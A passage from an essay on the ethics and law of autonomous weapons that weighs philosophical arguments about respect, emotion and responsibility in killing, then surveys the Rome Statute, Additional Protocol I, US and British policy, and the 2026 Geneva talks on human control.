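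Dombrovszki thinks the objection that machines kill without moral reasons fails to separate weapons from cars. A driverless car may also have to choose which of two people to hit, and it too would choose without moral reasons. Unlike a weapon, it isn't sent out to kill, so it will face such a choice only rarely and by accident. The comparison is still a problem for the objection, because hardly anyone minds that a car brakes for a child without caring about her. People seem to accept behaviour without moral reasons when it protects someone and to object when it kills, which suggests that they object to how the person killed was treated.

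### Respect between enemies

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "War and Massacre" (1972) that people owe each other a kind of respect even in war. Whatever someone intentionally does to another person should be aimed at him as a *subject*, someone with his own point of view, and should respond to something about him. A soldier may shoot an enemy because the enemy is fighting, but may not kill the enemy's family to break his will, because that would use their deaths to affect someone else.

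In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) applies Nagel's principle to autonomous weapons. The principle seems to require a relationship between the killer and the person killed. But when a robot selects a man, Sparrow writes, there is in some fundamental sense "no one who decides" whether he should live or die.

He then raises a difficulty for his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only the officer's tool, the relationship is between her and the people it kills, and it may not matter that she does not know who they are. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point a thousand kilometres away seldom knows who is there. A soldier who buries a mine cannot know who will step on it, because that is not yet settled. If they can have the right sort of relationship with their victims, so can the officer who uses the robot.

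Sparrow adds that the comparison could also make us think worse of the older weapons, since many people are uneasy about landmines. And he finds it hard to call a machine a mere tool when its advocates praise it for making complex decisions by itself. But he grants that some autonomous weapons now in development will probably have no agency, and for those he relies on a different argument.

What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. Societies may disagree about what counts as mutilation, but a soldier who ignores a shared understanding of it does wrong. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He interprets this as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin.

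Such an understanding can give the officer a real reason not to launch the drones, especially if the people in the valley share it and she knows they will see the attack as contempt. But it is a less secure basis for a ban than Sparrow would like. Survey respondents may have feared malfunctions or been thinking of robots in films. Skerker and colleagues doubt that such answers are decisive, and point out that other weapons widely considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Public feeling could also change. If people became as used to autonomous weapons as they are to missiles, Sparrow's argument from convention would lose most of its force, even if the machines still understood no more about death than they do now.

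Skerker and colleagues offer an argument that doesn't depend on what most people think. It begins with the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other, whichever side is in the right. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A soldier who kills an enemy within the rules of war does not wrong him, because each has ceded to the other side's soldiers his right not to be attacked.
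2. A person can cede this right only to someone capable of having duties, which requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. A machine has no such understanding, because it has no projects of its own to care about and no sense that it will die.
4. So soldiers have not ceded the right to machines, and an officer cannot pass her own permission to kill on to one.
5. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against them therefore wrongs them.

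They compare the officer to an accountant. A client who lets him see her financial records has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. Nor can an executive hand over a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

Ordinary weapons would be different on this argument because a person chooses the target, whether he is firing a rifle or launching a missile from a distant submarine. An autonomous weapon targets people on its own. Skerker and colleagues say that it would also wrong the enemy to attack him with trained dogs, children or sociopathic killers, since none of them can bear the relevant duties. They think the machine is even less capable of bearing them than the sociopath, who at least knows what his own life is worth to him.

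But they grant that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is merely the means by which a person kills. The drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, which as far as anyone knows only matched images, was such a weapon. Their argument is about future machines that could obey the rules as well as soldiers do without understanding them. They think this is possible because a machine might make up for its lack of moral understanding by identifying people more accurately and reacting faster. Such a machine must have enough agency to come between the officer and the man it kills, but too little to receive permission to kill him. The example of the dogs shows that something can have this much agency, but it is less clear that a better image-matching program ever would.

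The larger difficulty is the theory of ceded rights. If McMahan is right about liability, the gunman with the hostage lost his right by what he did, rather than by ceding it to the police in particular, and it is hard to see how he could complain that a machine had stopped him. He might still have a complaint if the police used a method meant to humiliate him, so McMahan's view allows that a method can be disrespectful, but it does not make every use of an autonomous weapon a violation of rights. Skerker and colleagues leave conscripts aside and try to explain why people who accept the traditional view find death by robot so offensive, not to convince those who reject it. One of the three admits that he finds it no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

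They extend the argument to civilians, who in their view accept some risk from soldiers, but only from soldiers able to weigh their lives with proper reluctance. But if the drones endangered fewer people, a shepherd might well prefer them to a patrol. Sparrow warns against treating this preference as consent, because the army is in effect telling the shepherd to accept the drones or face its soldiers, and he has agreed to neither. That is true, but his preference still counts for something. If the army is going to attack anyway, an officer who chose the more dangerous method out of respect for the shepherd would find it hard to justify that choice to the shepherd's family.

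### Sparing people the burden

On the arguments so far, something is lost if nobody has to bear the burden of killing. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that autonomous machines can be valuable partly because they relieve people of such burdens. He discusses machines in general and focuses on *tragic choices*, in which moral considerations conflict and every option means giving up something of value. He says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it themselves and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person only moves the suffering, but a machine does not suffer. Danaher concludes that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap.

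A strike might prevent a massacre but kill an enemy commander's two daughters. If the strike is justified no matter who orders it, one might ask what good it does for a young officer to spend years thinking about the girls. Letting a machine decide would spare her that and the moral exploitation that Robillard and Strawser describe.

But somebody would first have to tell the machine how many bystanders it may kill to prevent a given number of deaths. That person would be making the tragic choice for every house the machine ever attacks, including this one. He might not feel it as a tragic choice, because he would be typing a number into a form before any particular girls were in danger. The machine would then relieve the officer but hide the choice from the person who made it, which looks more like Danaher's self-deception than like relief. The Blog of the APA essay supports this description,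 arguing that machines get their goals from us and can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. It also quotes the view that responsibility belongs to the whole system and not solely to its machine parts. If this is right, there is often no responsibility gap to welcome.

Relieving soldiers of the emotional burden of killing seems more acceptable when the killing is just, which is the condition Walzer set for giving a firing squad blanks. In the valley, the drones kill only fighters who are liable to attack. Sparing a soldier nightmares about them seems a real benefit, even if feeling some regret would have made him a better person. But when a weapon is going to kill children, somebody ought to find the decision hard. An army that arranges for nobody to find it hard has removed a reason to look for another way.

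Purves, Jenkins and Strawser drew a more cautious conclusion from the same worry about burdens. They agreed that neither a sociopath nor a machine would suffer from making hard moral choices, but denied that this made either preferable to an ordinary soldier. They concluded instead that a society should send to war only people who are reasonably able to make such choices.

### The same objections applied to a person at a screen

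Objections to a machine's lack of feeling may also apply to people. The table applies each objection to Daniel, who checked his target and calmly approved it, and to Felix, who approved it just as calmly without looking. This time, the target is a real militant rather than a baker. The last column covers the idealized psychopath at the same screen.

| What the objection demands | Does it condemn Daniel? | Does it condemn Felix? | Does it condemn the psychopath? |
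|---|---|---|---|
| Someone should lose sleep (Scharre, Rosert and Sauer) | Only if neither he nor anyone else ever does | Only if neither he nor anyone else ever does | Not if someone else does |
| A person should weigh each decision afresh (Heyns) | No | Yes | Yes, if he gives the man's life no weight |
| The killer should risk his life (Johnson and Axinn) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The killer should act for the right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | No, if he checked out of concern | Probably | Yes |
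| The method should not express contempt (Sparrow) | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| The killer should be able to grasp the value of life (Skerker and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |

None of these objections shows that Daniel is wrong to be calm. He fails the demand for sacrifice because he is safe, and he would fail it just as much if he were in tears. Scharre's question is a problem for him only if neither he nor anyone else involved ever comes to feel troubled.

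Felix is a harder case for the respect claim. Skerker and colleagues say that respect depends on the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a person uses it. They do not think an experienced soldier loses his permission to kill if he comes to do it without much emotion. Felix has this capacity, so on their view he does not disrespect the militant in the way a machine would. Yet he gave the man's life no thought, and it is hard to say what the militant gained from Felix's being able to think about him.

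A defender could answer that Felix can improve. His commander can reproach him, and he may see a reason to stop when he opens the next file. Nobody can appeal to a drone in that way. This is a good reason to prefer people to machines, but it helps only those whose files Felix has not yet opened, not the militant he has already killed.

If the respect claim requires a killer to use his understanding, and not merely to have it, it implies that much of what people now do at screens is wrong. Schwarz and Renic describe systems in which a person may have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. They call this a mechanised task, although a person performs it. Someone who objects to the drones in the valley because nothing in them considered the men they killed should object to this arrangement for the same reason.

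## What do law and military policy ask of the human who decides?

Felix gave no thought to the man he killed. A lawyer could object to his conduct on several grounds, but not because he felt nothing. International criminal law deals with what a person intended and knew, and the laws of war deal with what he did to check his target. Feelings matter mainly at sentencing, where remorse can shorten a prison term. Some national laws do treat indifference to human life as making a killing worse.

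### Intent, knowledge and remorse

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it, and he intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. He has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. A person can meet all these conditions regardless of his emotional state.

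This standard lets many careless people go free. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors must show that he meant civilians to be the object of the attack. Felix would escape conviction because he thought he was killing a militant, as would the soldier in Heller's example who mistakes an ambulance for a tank.

In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed many civilians who had come to collect fuel. Klein had checked at least seven times, through an intermediary, whether an informant was sure that only insurgents were there. But he had turned down the pilots' offer to fly low over the site first as a warning. German prosecutors closed the case because he had believed there were no civilians present. He may still have neglected precautions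 by refusing the pilots' offer, since a person can do that without intending to harm any civilian.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, uses a broader term, making it a serious crime to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. On this interpretation, Felix may be guilty if he realised that the man could be a civilian and approved the strike anyway. If the possibility never occurred to him, he is not guilty, and his case poses the same difficulty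 for the law as it does for the volitionists.

Distress does not save a defendant from conviction. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in July 1995 and thought he had killed about seventy people. He said he had refused at first, and that his superiors told him to join the victims if he felt sorry for them. The tribunal convicted him but treated his remorse as one reason for a lighter sentence, eventually five years. Judges who reward remorse seem to accept that a person ought to regret such a killing. But they are sentencing people for crimes, so their practice does not show whether someone who kills justifiably ought to feel anything.

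### When a commander should have known

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew about them, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also result from his failure to control his forces properly. "Should have known" can cover a commander who never considered the matter, so Article 28 reaches some inattention that Article 30 does not.

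The court's judges have considered whether a commander's motives matter. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese militia whose men murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, partly because they thought he had taken measures against the crimes mainly to protect his militia's reputation. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018. They accepted that motives could help show whether measures were genuine, but held that wanting to protect a reputation did not in itself make a measure less necessary or reasonable. The version of Daniel who checks his targets only because the software keeps a log could rely on similar reasoning.

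Article 28 is less useful against the commander who imposed the twenty-second limit, because it applies only when his subordinates have committed a crime. If the officer honestly mistakes a baker for a militant, she has probably committed no crime, and neither has a drone that hits the wrong man. Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander with a crime of his own. In the hypothetical review, he knew that about seven of every hundred entries would lead to a wrongful strike, so he was aware that mistakes would happen in the ordinary course of events. But prosecutors would still have to show that he meant civilians to be the object of attack, and this would be hard to prove because he wanted every strike to hit a militant.

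### Extreme indifference

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under the code, a reckless killing is normally manslaughter, but it is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". A killer is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act.

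A court can find that a killer was indifferent in this sense without finding out how he felt. In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a 1946 Pennsylvania case under an older rule of the same kind, a seventeen-year-old put a revolver loaded with one cartridge against a younger friend's side and pulled the trigger three times as a game. The third pull killed the boy. Malone had no quarrel with him and apologised at once, but the court upheld his murder conviction because he had taken such a risk with his friend's life for no good reason.

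American military law has a comparable offence, which covers killing through an inherently dangerous act that shows "wanton disregard of human life". These rules conflict with the condition claim, because it implies that a killer who felt no concern, and could feel none, would bear no responsibility. The rules do not make lawful strikes on enemy fighters criminal, and Felix's calm alone would not be enough to convict him.

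### Constant care

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, not launch attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), existing law, including this duty, already applies to autonomous weapons.

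A program's score can be evidence that someone is a militant, but an officer who only reads the score has not verified it. She would have to check whatever other information she could reasonably get, such as who answers the phone or how old the record is. Article 50 of the same Protocol requires her to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, though the treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. She can hardly claim to have had no doubt if she can see that nobody has checked an entry for months.

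When Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. On that reading, a twenty-second check may be enough in an emergency, but it is hardly enough when the target is asleep at home and will still be there in an hour. The duty also applies to the commander who set the limit, because he chose the method of attack.

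The table applies these rules to the four operators who approved the strike on the baker, assuming a court would treat them as people who decide on an attack.

| Rule | What it asks about the operator | Ruth and Daniel (checked) | Nora and Felix (did not check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, attacking civilians | Did the operator mean to attack a civilian? | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
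| Protocol I, attacking civilians "wilfully" | Did the operator mean to, or knowingly accept the risk? | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Protocol I, Article 57 | Did the operator do everything feasible to verify the target? | Complied | Did not comply |

All three rules treat Ruth and Daniel alike, although she was anguished and he was calm. Nora and Felix could fare differently under the second rule, but only if just one of them was aware of the risk. Article 57 comes closest to requiring concern, since it requires attention to the lives an attack may end. But it requires only that people act as a concerned person would, so someone who checks carefully because he fears a reprimand has complied. Failing to comply is not automatically a crime. Nora and Felix might face military discipline, or their state might have to pay compensation, even if no court convicts them.

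### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels"

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. American officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and how an army uses it.

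A commander can exercise such judgement by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. The weapon should finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or request further instructions. Those who authorise or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the laws of war. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

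By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not released the update President Trump ordered in June, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. It had revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a person initiates them. The chapter also suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

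A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. He was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future, so the two are compatible. But his assurance goes further than the directive requires, since the directive would allow a commander to treat monitoring as an appropriate level of judgement for some weapons.

### Britain's debate

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he considered this position consistent with government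 policy.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. The phrase "context-appropriate" is looser than that requirement, and Carns could argue that choosing a type of target and an area to search is enough involvement in some contexts. He pointed out that some British missiles already find and attack targets with little human involvement. According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, the government also assured a UN body in a report that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision and no plans to develop any. That assurance is harder to reconcile with Carns's remarks, because they could both be true only if setting a weapon's limits beforehand counts as supervising it.

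Britain is also buying software that helps people choose targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop decision-support tools for its Asgard programme, which aims to find and strike targets faster. If a person makes the final decision, the policy on weapons that select and attack targets may not apply to these tools, even though automation bias could make that decision a formality. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new British government has since strengthened its commitment to military AI.

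### Control or certification?

Governments that promise human control need some idea of what it is. The two conditions used in the hospital study come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who based them on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to people's reasons and to the facts that make those reasons relevant. The *tracing* condition requires someone to understand the system and to understand that others can legitimately hold him responsible for what it does.

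The software that listed the baker fails the tracking condition. The operators killed him as a militant, but the program listed him because of where his phone went. Having a person approve the target solves this problem only if that person can notice when the two differ. A weapon that reliably recognises tanks in an empty desert might satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions with nobody watching it, provided someone who understood it sent it there. Neither condition requires that person to feel anything. But someone who could not see why others might rightly blame him would fail the tracing condition, which may rule out the idealized psychopath.

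Diplomats in Geneva have focused on making sure that an attack is lawful, rather than on the philosophers' concern that someone can rightly answer for it. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of government experts, asked states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. The group's final report, from September 2026, treats control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law. These texts may not add much to states' existing duties. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control.

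The expert group addressed responsibility separately in its March 2026 draft, which recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed this and added that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it. This claim goes too far if it means that a commander who releases a weapon he cannot control escapes blame, since releasing it may be what he did wrong.

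Heller prefers *certification*, in which people establish before a weapon enters service that it can operate within the laws of war, and then need not supervise each attack. This fits his view that frightened and tired people are poor supervisors. States already have a similar duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires them to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal.

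Rigorous certification is demanding. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in a thousand attacks, testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon. Otherwise the result would not apply to cases like Filler's farmers, whom an algorithm trained in cities took for enemies. A certificate covers the weapon's general accuracy, so an officer may learn from it that her software is right nine times out of ten, but not whether the man in this house is one of the mistakes. An army that certified its systems well would still need people to take precautions in each attack, or at least to decide where attacks are safe enough without a further check.

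### What states agreed in Geneva

The expert group adopted its non-binding final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the automatic transcript of that meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the group agreed on, among other things, a requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risks, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

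It also describes the weapons it covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the agreed description, a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Sari points out that "capable of" could bring in sensors and software that have only the potential to feed data to such a weapon, and states might then have to review them as parts of a weapon. A program that only produces a list for the officer would seem to fall outside the description, but one that could also pass its list straight to a drone might fall within it.

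American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post report that IANS summarises. They removed a provision that would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. That provision was the part of the text closest to the officer's situation. Such a rule would not be of much use unless it also specified what the reviewer must check, because a twenty-second glance might otherwise satisfy it.

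Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control important but said each state should choose its form. He saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria's delegate said the result was well below her country's expectations but wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

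The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks and warships. This limit would exclude bridges and houses, even when the enemy's use of them makes them lawful targets. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable. Its rules would forbid the officer to send her drones into the valley, even if the drones never made a mistake. They would not forbid her to approve names on a list, because a person decides on each of those strikes.

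By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, a majority, but the convention works by consensus. Before the November review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

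Under the compromise, the expert group will work on an instrument for two more years and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for such a mandate. Any party can still block a binding protocol when the group reports. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did over landmines in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the landmine treaty.
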